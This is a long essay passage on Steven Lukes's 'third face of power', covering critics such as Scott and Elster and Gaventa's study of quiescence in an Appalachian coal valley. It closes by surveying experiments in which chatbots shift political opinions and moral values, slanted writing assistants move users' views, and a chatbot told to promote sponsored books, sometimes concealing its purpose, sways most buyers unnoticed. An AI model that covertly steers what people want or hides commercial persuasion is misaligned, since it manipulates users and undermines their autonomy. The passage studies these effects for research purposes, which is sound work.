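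Hay's other criticism was that Lukes had mixed the analysis of power with the criticism of power. For Hay, whether A shaped B's wants is a factual question, separate from the ethical question of whether this was wrong. Lukes does not think the two can be completely separated, because any estimate of how much power someone has depends on which effects matter most. For example, saying that a judge who can impose the death penalty has more power than one who cannot requires a judgment about what is important in people's lives.

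An investigator can nevertheless largely follow Hay by first describing how people's wants changed and who changed them, and then stating separately by what standard the change was harmful. Readers who reject the standard can still use the description.

### People who only pretend to agree

The political scientist James Scott raised a different doubt in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), questioning whether the victims of domination are deceived at all. He distinguished a thick theory of false consciousness, in which people come to believe in the values that justify their subordination, from a thin one, in which they only come to think it natural and inevitable, and so resign themselves to it.

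Scott thought that both theories were generally wrong about slaves, serfs and Untouchables. Such people pretended to respect their masters because anything else was dangerous. Among themselves, in slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings, they said what they thought, and they put some of it into jokes, songs and folk tales that their masters could not easily punish. They could also imagine a world without masters, or one with the positions reversed. Slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, which suggested to Scott that they overestimated their chances rather than despairing of change. He allowed exceptions for people with a real prospect of moving up, and for a few prisons and camps where inmates had no private space to talk.

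Lukes accepts much of this evidence but not the general conclusion. Scott drew it mostly from societies that controlled people by open force, which he himself argued makes people less likely to comply willingly. His findings may therefore be weak evidence about places where the pressure is milder and harder to see. He interpreted obedience as a tactic even where he had no record of private conversations, so he assumed what he needed to show. A person may also pretend to hold some beliefs and sincerely hold others, as when a serf despises his lord but believes that God appointed the king.

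Both sides' arguments give an investigator reason to find out what people say when nobody powerful is listening. If tenants praise the landlord in public and mock him at home, he may have power over them, but he has not shaped their opinion of him.

People may also comply for reasons that involve neither deception nor pretence. The sociologist Charles Tilly listed several possible explanations for why subordinate people do not constantly rebel. They may get enough in return to put up with their position, or something else they value, such as esteem, may tie them to it. They may lack the means to resist, or force and inertia may hold them in place. Tilly thought all the explanations were partly right, and Lukes agrees, adding that the list may not be complete. Only one of them, that people remain unaware of their true interests, describes the third face, so an investigator has to consider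 the others before settling on it.

### Shaped wants with nobody shaping them

Clarissa Hayward compared schools in which teachers inevitably trained their pupils in the norms around them. She argued that social boundaries like these norms limit what everyone can do, including people who seem powerful, and that power can operate through them without any powerful agent. She considers it a mistake to begin by asking who has the power.

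Lukes argues that to attribute power to people is to hold them responsible for something they could have done differently. He illustrates this with the housing market of a large city. Many people may be unable to afford a decent home because of thousands of separate decisions by buyers, lenders, builders and planners, none of whom intended that result. But politicians or companies who could remedy the shortage and do not are powerful, even if they did nothing to create it. He also warns against what he calls the paranoid fallacy, the assumption that wherever people are powerless, someone must be oppressing them.

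An investigator can use both approaches here, much as with the distinction between covert control and general bias. Hayward's approach is better at revealing norms that nobody chose, such as a shared belief in a town that girls do not become engineers. Lukes would then ask whether anyone could change the norm. If no person or organisation could, even by acting with others, he would not call it an exercise of power, although it still limits people's lives.

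The philosopher Jon Elster offered a rival explanation of why people are content in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called the result an adaptive preference, a want that people unknowingly adjust to fit what they can get. The fox's mind does this without anyone deceiving it, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something unattainable.

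Elster also criticised Lukes directly. He argued that resignation can be convenient for rulers without their having caused it, and that anyone who says they did cause it must explain how. He also doubted that rulers could produce resignation on purpose, because he thought it was a state of mind that arises only as a by-product of something else. Sleep is similar, in that trying hard to fall asleep tends to keep people awake.

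Lukes agrees that a claim of manipulation needs evidence, but sees no reason why some people could not deliberately teach others to accept a subordinate position. His main example is John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian women in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill wrote that men wanted willing slaves rather than forced ones, and used education to get them. Girls learned from their earliest years that it was their duty and their nature to live for others. As adults they depended on their husbands for almost everything, so it made sense to please men. Mill identified a mechanism and who benefited from it, and noted that more and more women could see what was happening to them. However, this is one observer's description, and he did not compare these women with others raised differently.

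The two explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Suppose a landlord refuses every request for repairs until the tenants stop wanting any. Elster's theory may correctly describe how the tenants' wants changed, but the landlord still exercised power by refusing the repairs, whether or not he tried to influence what the tenants wanted. If a worldwide shortage of parts had made repairs impossible, the tenants might have adapted in the same way, and nobody would have exercised power over them. An investigator should therefore ask who or what restricted people's options, as well as how their wants changed in response.

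A 1944 survey, made well known by the economist Amartya Sen, shows how difficult it is to interpret contentment. Researchers in India asked widows and widowers about their health in the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Among the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although women were generally worse off in health and nutrition. No widows described their health as indifferent, while 45.6 per cent of widowers did. That leaves 2.9 per cent of widowers and 2.5 per cent of widows who presumably said they were ill. Nearly the whole gap was therefore in the vaguer category, where people's expectations can most affect their answers.

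Sen concluded that the widows had quietly accepted deprivation. Lukes notes that they may have adapted their behaviour rather than their preferences, following a custom that widows should not complain. The survey cannot show which explanation is right. It also cannot show whether anyone taught the widows to expect so little, or whether they adapted by themselves as Elster's fox did.

### What changed in 2005

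In the second edition of his book, Lukes redefined power as a capacity that may never be used, and he called his earlier mistake of equating power with its use the "exercise fallacy". The correction matters for the third face because power can shape what people want even when an investigator finds no campaign to influence them. Tenants can adjust their hopes because they know their landlord could refuse them, even if he never has.

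He also gave examples of people whose power can help those subject to it, such as teachers, parents, orchestra conductors and sports coaches. Domination, by contrast, leaves people less free to live as their "own nature and judgment dictate", a phrase from the philosopher Spinoza. By that standard, a music teacher who changes what pupils want to listen to is not necessarily dominating them.

Lukes also conceded that he had written as if each person had a single set of interests. People have many, and these conflict. A Christian who refuses life-saving treatment because she believes it violates God's will has an interest in staying alive and another in living by her faith. It is not obvious which is the real one.

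Lukes's largest concession was that real interests depend on the investigator's purpose, framework and methods, all of which need justifying. For example, under a theory that explains politics by material gain, the real interest of the steelworkers of Gary might be their wages. Under a theory of rational choice that considers what they could have had with wider options, their best interest would be pollution controls across the whole United States, which would have given them clean air without losing jobs to other towns. Under a theory of basic human needs, the starting point would be their need for healthy lungs.

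This reply to Benton concedes his complaint that the observer chooses the standard. Two investigators could agree on every fact about the steelworkers and still disagree about whether U.S. Steel had dominated them. Lukes does not regard that as a defect, since he has always held that people with different moral and political views will keep arguing about what power is. An investigator should at least choose and state a framework before collecting evidence, because otherwise it is too easy to pick whichever one gives the desired verdict.

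### Three usable senses of "real interests"

The first sense of real interests is informed and autonomous preference, or what people would choose if they had the relevant facts and were free of the power in question. This is closest to Lukes's 1974 position. The political theorist William Connolly gave a demanding version, on which one policy is more in your interest than another if you would choose its results after experiencing the results of both. An investigator who uses this sense has to say which facts and influences are relevant, find people who approximate those conditions, and accept what they choose. If well-informed people with real alternatives still choose a life of deference, the investigator cannot still describe that choice as contrary to their real interests.

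The second sense is objective needs, the things people require for almost any life they might want, such as food, health, shelter and physical safety. Sen and Nussbaum have developed this idea into accounts of what people must be able to do and be to live a fully human life. Lukes explains that on this view, something that damages your health is against your interests even if you actively seek it. The advantage is that an investigator can measure illness or hunger without guessing what anyone would have wanted. But someone who uses this sense has to defend the list of needs to people from other cultures and be willing to say that a contented person is mistaken. Showing harm is also not enough to show power, since an illness may be nobody's doing.

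The third sense concerns how people came to have their wants. West proposed it to avoid the paradox of emancipation. According to Social Theory Applied, he held that A exercises power when A intrudes on how B forms interests, so nobody else has to say what those interests are. Elster similarly distinguishes autonomous from adaptive wants by whether people control the process that produces their desires. An investigator using this sense can look for lies, hidden information, threats and the removal of alternatives, many of which leave records.

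It is hard to say which ways of shaping people's wants are acceptable. Everyone acquires most of their wants from other people, and the philosopher Charles Taylor points out that it would be absurd to call children dominated because they learn to like the food their families give them. Lukes was inclined to say both that even honest argument is a form of power, because A causes B to change course, and that it is not, because B freely accepts A's reasons.

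Reasonable people can disagree about less open methods such as "nudging". A canteen that puts fruit at eye level leaves every choice available and may improve people's health. In his preface for Circus Bazaar, Lukes reports the objection that such designs exploit lapses in people's thinking without their awareness, and that teaching people to understand risks may work better. Someone who judges wants by how they formed must take a side in this debate, and must accept that a bad process can produce a want that is good for the person.

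The three senses can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose the head's newsletters left out a study showing that pupils with heavy homework slept too little. The process that shaped the parents' preference was then a bad one. Suppose also that parents who later read the study, and could move their children to a school with less homework, still preferred the heavy load. Their informed preference then matches their earlier one. If the pupils are sleeping an hour less than their health requires, the homework also keeps them from meeting an objective need. If an investigator wrote only that the heavy homework was "against the families' real interests", readers could not tell which of these findings the claim was based on.

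## How Gaventa studied quiescence in an Appalachian valley

John Gaventa, Lukes's doctoral student at Oxford, looked for evidence of shaped wants in an American coal valley. His book *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) studied the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, where a British company owned most of the land and many residents were poor. Gaventa asked why people in such an unequal place mostly did not protest, and under what conditions they began to. He called the lack of visible protest "quiescence". In his opening question, he allowed that an observer might only "appear to find" it, since people might be less quiet than they looked.

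### Coal wealth and poverty

*In Appalachia*, a 1973 article in the magazine *Southern Exposure* that drew partly on Gaventa's research, gives figures for the valley from about the time he studied it. The article argues that the company's property was a form of theft, which is a reason for caution about its account of the company's motives.

The American Association, Ltd., of London owned about 50,000 acres, or roughly 85 per cent of the valley. Gaventa later put the share at 90 per cent in *Inequality, Power and Participation*. Mining firms took more than 2.2 million tons of coal a year from this land and paid royalties of 20 cents to a dollar a ton, which would come to at least $440,000 a year. The company's chairman, Sir Denys Lowson, was a former Lord Mayor of London who controlled an estimated 88 companies.

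In the valley, 30 per cent of the workforce had no job, and over 70 per cent of residents had incomes below $4,000 a year. Coal-mining jobs in the county had fallen from 1,230 in 1952 to 282 in 1958 as underground mines closed. Strip mining, in which companies blast away the side or top of a mountain to reach the coal, needed far fewer workers and filled streams with silt.

The company also paid little tax. In Claiborne County, Tennessee, it owned 17 per cent of the land surface and perhaps 90 per cent of the coal reserves, but in 1970 it provided only 3 per cent of local revenue. The county valued large areas of untouched coal at $25 an acre, less than its cheapest farmland. This is better evidence of low taxation than the company's share of the surface, because a house or shop is worth far more per acre than a forest. Property tax was the main source of local revenue, so the low valuation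 left less money for schools and health care.

Given these figures, an outsider might expect protest. To learn whether residents saw their situation the same way, Gaventa had to find out what they thought of it and what they had tried to do about it.

### Gaventa's method

Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of study notes on the first chapter of Gaventa's book, explains that he began with history because he wanted to know whether an apparent agreement had arisen by choice or because power had shaped it. He used courthouse records, old newspapers and interviews to trace how the company's control had grown since its arrival.

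He then compared different periods and places. If similarly poor people protested where the powerful had less control over them, poverty alone could not explain the valley's silence. *Power and Powerless* (2014), a student essay with page references to the book, reports that nearby mining communities in similar conditions had formed militant organisations. Gaventa used these communities much as Crenson had used East Chicago in his study of air pollution.

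For the recent past, Gaventa examined how people voted in local and union elections and what they risked by voting differently. He also looked beyond the places where officials made decisions, because people who take no part in politics leave few traces there. He used interviews and local media to try to establish whether other residents had come to hold the ideas that powerful people promoted.

Finally, he closely watched moments when power weakened or residents received outside help. These were the "abnormal times" that Lukes had recommended studying.

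Gaventa also said that if he could not show how power had produced the silence, or that people would have acted differently without that power, he would have to conclude that the silence might reflect genuine agreement. For example, his explanation would have been weaker if residents had gained allies and safe homes but still raised no complaint, or if communities with much weaker landlords had been equally quiet. This test is a reasonable answer to Wolfinger's worry that nobody could tell suppressed demands from a mistaken theory.

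Gaventa still needed a way to choose which cases of quiescence to study. He followed the political scientist Frederick Frey, who suggested looking for a glaring inequality that the people with less had made no attempt to reduce. This rule helps in choosing a case, but it relies on the researcher's judgement of which inequalities are glaring, and it cannot show that the people affected minded the inequality.

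### The founding boom

Between 1888 and 1892, British investors put about $20 million into the area around Cumberland Gap. Alexander Arthur, a Scottish-Canadian businessman, wanted to make it a centre for coal, iron and steel. His company, the American Association, built the town of Middlesborough, Kentucky, and acquired an estimated 80,000 acres there and in neighbouring valleys.

Southern Exposure reports that some families sold their land for fifty cents or a dollar an acre without knowing or caring what the coal was worth. One mountain was reportedly traded for a hog rifle. Residents said that the company's agents had people jailed and offered to post bail in return for their land, or burned out those who refused to sell. These stories had passed through families for about 80 years, and many courthouse records had burned or disappeared, so it is hard to know how common such methods were.

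The land purchases are evidence of several kinds of power. People driven out by fire lost an open conflict. Others sold cheaply because nobody told them about the coal. They lacked information, but their underlying wants need not have changed, since they might always have wanted a fair price without knowing what it was.

Gaventa found better evidence for the third face in how the company and its supporters described the new town. According to *Power and Powerlessness*, they exaggerated the benefits of industry and promised that anyone who worked hard could share in them. They called mountain life dirty and primitive. They also replaced the familiar names of towns and schools but let the mines keep local names, which made the mines sound locally owned. Gaventa thought this made residents less likely to develop a rival view of what was happening.

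In 1891 people at a three-hour mass meeting in Middlesborough's opera hall thanked the company's officers. The meeting was supposedly the largest and most enthusiastic the town had ever seen. But the town was full of newcomers who had moved there to profit from the boom, and nearly everyone depended on the company. Their gratitude is little evidence of how the farmers who had lost their land felt. In the early 1970s residents still commonly pointed to a mountain and said, "They stole it from my daddy," so some farmers' families evidently never accepted the loss.

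The boom ended with the financial panic of 1893. The company had mortgaged its 80,000 acres for $1.5 million, and in 1894 a federal court ordered a public auction. A new company with essentially the same shareholders bought the land back for $25,000, or about 31 cents an acre. The auctioneer soon became the new company's general manager. Creditors sued, alleging fraud, but the records of those cases have also burned or disappeared.

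The crash alone does not show whether Gaventa's claim about ideas is right. If people had accepted the company only because it promised prosperity, they should have turned against it when the prosperity vanished. But the company still owned the land under their homes, so any silence after 1894 could have come from a lasting belief in progress or from dependence on the company as their landlord.

### Protest and defeat in the 1930s

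Gaventa devoted a chapter to the rise and "quelling" of protest between 1929 and 1933. In January 1932 the Communist-led National Miners Union called a strike in Bell County, which includes Middlesborough, and in neighbouring Harlan County. The strike collapsed within months amid arrests, beatings and the killing of a young organiser.

This conflict shows that miners in the area could see their treatment as unjust and organise against it, so it is hard to blame the later silence on a naturally passive mountain culture. Miners also learned what could happen to people who protested, so they had good reason to be afraid afterwards.

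Gaventa's theory needs more than that, because he wanted to explain how people behaved 40 years later. The best evidence would be testimony from residents who mentioned the strike when explaining why they would not join a new campaign. Without such testimony, the closure of the mines in the 1950s could explain some of the silence, since many of the people most likely to organise had to leave the valley to look for work.

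### Voting for the people in charge

In local elections, valley residents usually supported candidates who favoured the company. In *Power and Powerlessness*, Gaventa examines the risks of voting against these candidates. A pluralist might instead conclude from the votes that residents approved of how the company ran things.

A group of local landowners, whom residents called "the Family," acted as go-betweens for the company. The Family had influence over jobs, company housing and welfare payments, and people who lived in company houses or worked on company land knew that it expected their votes. Many residents spent their food stamps only at the company store, although prices there were higher, because they feared losing their welfare payments or their homes if they shopped elsewhere.

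Some of these fears were well founded. Southern Exposure interviewed Lewis Lowe, a miner who had worked in the valley for 46 years. The company had evicted him twice to make way for strip mining, once in midwinter, giving him, his wife and their six children three days' notice. Its general manager, Alvarado Funk, openly favoured depopulating the valley. He said residents and the company would both be better off "if they would be off our lands".

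A vote under these conditions is weak evidence of either approval or shaped wants. A researcher could separate fear from belief by comparing tenants in company houses with neighbours who owned their homes and had no other ties to the company. If the homeowners voted the same way, fear of eviction could not be the main reason for their choice.

### The miners' union elections of 1969 and 1972

The elections in the United Mine Workers of America are harder to explain, because the union was supposed to represent the miners against the coal companies. In 1969 Joseph "Jock" Yablonski ran against the union's president, Tony Boyle, and lost. On New Year's Eve, about three weeks after the vote, gunmen murdered Yablonski, his wife and their daughter at home.

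The murder plot involved the union district that covered the valley, District 19 in East Tennessee and Kentucky. TribLive reports that Boyle had met Albert Pass, the district's secretary-treasurer, and that Pass planned the hiring of the killers. During the campaign, Pass had threatened Yablonski's life in coded language in front of the union's board, according to CrimeReads' *How the 1969 Murders of a Labor Leader and His Family Changed*.

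According to Workplace Fairness' *Miners for Democracy Encourage Unions*, the US Department of Labor then spent several years investigating violence, intimidation, vote-tampering and misuse of union money by Boyle's supporters. The government ran a new election in 1972. Yablonski's supporters nominated Arnold Miller, a disabled miner from West Virginia, and he won.

Miners in the valley mostly stayed loyal to the old leadership and opposed the reformers. This loyalty is perhaps Gaventa's best evidence that people supported leaders who harmed them, but it has several possible causes. Earlier bullying might explain the 1969 vote, but the murders cannot, because they happened afterwards. By 1972 every miner knew about the murders, but government supervision of that year's vote made it harder to tamper with ballots or punish someone for an individual vote. Fear of being found out therefore cannot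 fully explain whatever support Boyle kept in 1972.

Miners could still have feared what would happen if the reformers won, for instance to their pensions. They may also have been sincerely loyal to a union that had earned it. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, recalls seeing pictures of John L. Lewis on the walls of many homes. Lewis had led the union for four decades and won its members a health and pension fund, and some miners may have voted for Boyle because they saw him as Lewis's heir. A researcher would need to find out what these miners knew about Boyle's conduct before concluding that anyone had manipulated them.

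### Campaigns against the company

In the early 1970s residents began to challenge the American Association openly. Save Our Cumberland Mountains, a group of about 200 people from five coal counties in Tennessee, campaigned against strip mining and the low taxes on coal land. In the valley, a community development council had been asking for land for five years. The company would not consider giving up half an acre for a health clinic, but after residents applied pressure, the council eventually acquired some company property to build on.

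These campaigns are strong evidence that residents' earlier silence did not mean they agreed. The development council's requests show that some people already wanted something the company would not give them. The tax campaign was different, because residents could hardly have resented a valuation of $25 an acre before they knew about it. Gaventa says that two of the region's main community groups grew out of research on who owned the land. In this case, missing information probably explains more of the silence than false beliefs do.

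Gaventa was part of this change. He worked in the region as a "scholar-activist" from 1971 to 1996 and prepared a report on coal taxes for Save Our Cumberland Mountains. Residents may have told him things they would have hidden from a stranger. But he also helped create the protest he was studying, so it shows that some residents were ready to act once they had outside help, not what they would have done without it.

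### How the three faces reinforce one another

Gaventa's main theoretical contribution was to explain how a series of defeats can turn into lasting silence. According to Knowt, he described a cycle that works roughly as follows:

1. A company wins open conflicts and gains land, money and control over jobs.
2. It uses these resources to make further challenges harder, for example by threatening evictions or by influencing who holds local office.
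3. People who expect to lose stop trying.
4. Since nobody contradicts the company in public, its account of why things are as they are goes unanswered.
5. People come to see their position as natural or unavoidable, and the company can spend less on fighting them and more on protecting its advantages.

For example, suppose a farmer sues the company to recover his land and loses. His son remembers the case and is deterred from suing. The grandson is the only one of the three with a mistaken idea of what is possible, because he grows up without hearing of anyone who challenged the company, and it never occurs to him that he could.

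Gaventa thought that a deliberate decision to withdraw could become an unconscious habit, which might continue even when the powerful could no longer punish anyone. People who felt powerless might then become more willing to accept the beliefs of those above them. This account of how fear becomes acceptance is plausible, but each step needs its own evidence. A researcher can best distinguish habit from fear by watching what people do after a threat has disappeared and they know it has.

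To rebel, people have to reverse the process. They must come to see a hardship as an injustice that someone could remedy, then organise, and only then try to win a decision. Gaventa expected success on one issue to make others easier to raise. In later work he treated the three faces as parts of a single spectrum. *Beyond the Prepositions* (Gaventa, 2020) calls them visible, hidden and invisible power, and adds that they work differently in the household, in local politics, and at national and global levels.

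### Scott's criticism and Gaventa's response

In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), James Scott, who doubted that dominated people are generally deceived, drew a different conclusion from Gaventa's evidence. He thought that the miners were resigned and even demoralised, but that this did not show they had accepted the ideas of the powerful. In Sedaka, the Malaysian village he studied, small farmers did not talk about land reform, yet they were enthusiastic when he raised it. Apparently they still wanted it but had stopped discussing it because it seemed out of reach.

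Scott also argued that Gaventa had overlooked resistance. People who cannot safely protest may work slowly, pretend to misunderstand orders or only pretend to obey. Scott complained that scholars tended to ignore such behaviour because it is neither open nor organised. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, he suggested that researchers reverse Gaventa's question and explain why people with so little power so often believe they can change their situation.

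In 2018, Gaventa called this one of the most useful criticisms of his book. He agreed that a researcher who asks only why people are quiet may underestimate how much they resist. In 2020, he wrote that he had been impressed by dozens of examples of resistance in the valley that he had missed earlier or that had emerged since.

If Gaventa missed resistance in the 1970s, his book exaggerated how quiet the valley was, but if the resistance came later, the book may have described its own time correctly. Many of his examples are groups that grew over the following 40 years, including Kentuckians for the Commonwealth, which organises across the state, and a community land trust. They support his prediction that people would act when they had more resources, but they are weak evidence that he had misjudged the earlier period.

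He did not fully accept Scott's approach, and warned that researchers who look only for resistance may celebrate small local actions without asking whether they lead to larger changes. He also found that the politics of national voting and local protest could differ. Donald Trump won about 80 per cent of the 2016 vote in the four counties the valley crosses, although the area had once been mostly Democratic. At the same time, local groups in the region were fighting mining companies over land and pollution. The county totals include many people from outside the valley, but they show why a presidential vote is a poor measure of whether people accept their landlord or employer.

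In *Extending Gaventa*, Abraham uses the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that power shapes people's sense of who they are. Abraham suggests that welfare fraud could be a way of resisting officials who try to mould claimants.

The valley's last coal mines closed in 2020, giving researchers another chance to see how residents behave when an old power weakens. Gaventa and Schwartzman (2026), in *Power and Just Transitions*, report that new forms of power emerged while old ones remained, so the closures do not provide a simple comparison between life with a powerful landowner and life without one.

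### Shaped wants or well-founded fear

Gaventa's evidence is strongest for fear and dependence. The company evicted people, the Family could influence residents' jobs and welfare, and an official of their own union district had helped arrange three murders. His evidence for resignation is also fairly good, since people who had repeatedly lost had reason to expect another defeat. His evidence that power had changed what residents wanted is much weaker. Some families still believed that the company had stolen their land, and although *Power and Powerless* largely accepts Gaventa's account of how power shaped residents' beliefs, it says that they expressed grievances without organising to pursue them.

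This does not rule out the third dimension, since Lukes's definition includes people who cannot imagine an alternative. But if a tenant rightly believes that the company will evict anyone who complains, its power over her comes from its ability to punish her. To show that the company had also shaped her view of what was possible, Gaventa would need to find that she still thought complaining was hopeless after it had become safe and had worked for other tenants.

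Shame would be better evidence of the third face of power than hopelessness, because the risk of eviction would not explain a sincere belief among miners that their own customs were inferior and that the company's managers deserved to rule them. The company's supporters promoted such beliefs in boom-era publicity, but the publicity does not show whether residents held them.

Scott's experience in Sedaka suggests that interviewers, including those who interview users of AI systems, should ask people what they would want if they could have it without being punished. Otherwise, people may never mention a possibility they have learned to regard as unrealistic. Miners who immediately said they wanted their land back would be keeping quiet out of fear or resignation. If miners instead thought the company was entitled to keep the land, the interviewer would still have to find out where that belief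 came from.

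## How to test whether AI changes what people want

Gaventa could not choose at random which families in the Clear Fork Valley heard the coal company's account of progress. Researchers who study AI can choose at random who talks to a chatbot, then compare those people with others who did not. Most of their trials set out to measure persuasion, which is broader than the third face of power. To be good evidence of the third face, a trial would have to show four things:

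1. People's wants changed, and not only their beliefs.
2. The change lasted after the conversation ended.
3. People did not notice the influence, or would disown the change if they learned how it came about.
4. The change served someone with control over the system.

A change in what people believe can look like a change in what they want. Suppose a housing office's AI assistant tells a tenant that an inspection for damp takes a year to arrange, and she decides not to ask for one. If she asks as soon as she learns that it takes two weeks, she wanted a dry flat all along. False beliefs can also keep people quiet, but correcting them may be enough to undo the effect. A trial can tell the two changes apart by correcting any false claims the system made and then asking people again what they want.

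Researchers also need to ask people whether they would disown a change. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI systems influencing users' opinions, more than opposed any other trait. The rest did not necessarily welcome it, since many may not have mentioned it.

### Political persuasion

The largest trials concern political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised agreement by 8.6 and 11.8 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36 to 42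 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The American experiment had over 2,300 participants, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Kamala Harris supporters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Donald Trump after talking with a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking with a pro-Harris one. A commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, reports that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

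*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' performance, even though they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written in their place.

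The AI's advantage seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The comparison applies to typed conversation between strangers, and a friend or a doctor might do better than a champion debater.

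Other forms of campaigning may also match a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, using 5,267 people and three policy issues. It found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. The model was older than some of those in the contest with debaters, but the result is a reason not to assume that a conversation is always more persuasive than an advertisement.

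AI can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Most of this effect came from people who already supported the cause. They acted on something they already wanted, so the increases are weak evidence that anyone's wants changed.

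The same experiments found no correlation between how much a method changed opinions and how much it changed behaviour. Each comparison covered only eight or 15 versions of the conversation, so it could have missed a modest correlation. But researchers cannot assume that a chatbot that changes opinions will also change behaviour, or the reverse.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) gave 336 people the same facts about American defence spending, framed by either pacifist or economically conservative values. The chatbot tended to persuade participants who shared its values and push those with opposing values the other way. The conversations changed how much people wanted the government to spend, but people's existing values seem to have determined the direction of the change.

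If a council uses a slanted model to divide a budget, the researcher should randomly assign whole panels to use the model, rather than individual members, because members who have read its advice will influence colleagues who have not. Sixty people in ten panels then provide only ten outcomes to compare.

### Slanted writing and sponsored advice

A system can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who used an assistant that tended to suggest text for one side wrote more in favour of that side and leaned towards it in a survey afterwards.

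A larger study followed in March 2026, with two experiments and 2,582 people, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting by people with criminal convictions, Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports. Users' opinions again moved towards the assistant's. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, but that figure comes from a brief news summary.

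Particle.news reports that opinions changed even among people who did not accept the suggested text, so the effect cannot come only from people inferring their opinions from what they have just written. Most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the slant or the change in their own views. Warnings about possible bias made little difference.

Shopping provides a better test of wants, because people choose something to keep. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of participants chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2 per cent did. When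 the chatbot also came with a visible "Sponsored" label and a warning, the figure was 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only 22 per cent of people who talked with the promotional chatbot noticed any bias. When the researchers told the model to hide its purpose, it persuaded fewer people (40.7 per cent), and 15 per cent noticed bias. There seems to be a trade-off between persuasion and concealment, but even the chatbot that hid its purpose was far more effective than the search page.

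The researchers then tested whether people stood by their choice by letting them keep the book or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it. When participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, so roughly one in seven of those who had wanted the book changed their minds. But the offer shows only whether people preferred the book to a dollar. Someone who kept it might have preferred a different book, and most people probably had no strong preference among unfamiliar titles to begin with.

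### Values, moral judgements and flattery

A few trials measure something deeper than an opinion on one policy. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) randomly assigned 200 American adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a fixed text. Participants had to advise someone with a real dilemma, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner did not want to live. The researchers told the models to help with the reasoning without recommending anything or promoting any values.

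Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. After the conversation, those who had used a chatbot gave more weight to personal goals such as success, and less to obligations towards others, than those who had read the text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. It had almost disappeared within half an hour, by the end of the next task, which nobody did with AI.

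Two other trials found changes that lasted two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later, but only 26 people provided complete data for that comparison.

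The design makes these results hard to interpret. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, even without any persuasion. The scenarios in the control condition had average ratings near the midpoint, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction of the argument at random for each scenario would have been more convincing. They also describe the effect as growing over the fortnight, although the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant.

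*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that a conversation made its 400 participants more intellectually humble, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was almost the same after 14 days. This is better evidence that a conversation can have a lasting effect on character, but it does not suggest domination. Someone who has become more willing to admit mistakes may well be harder to manipulate.

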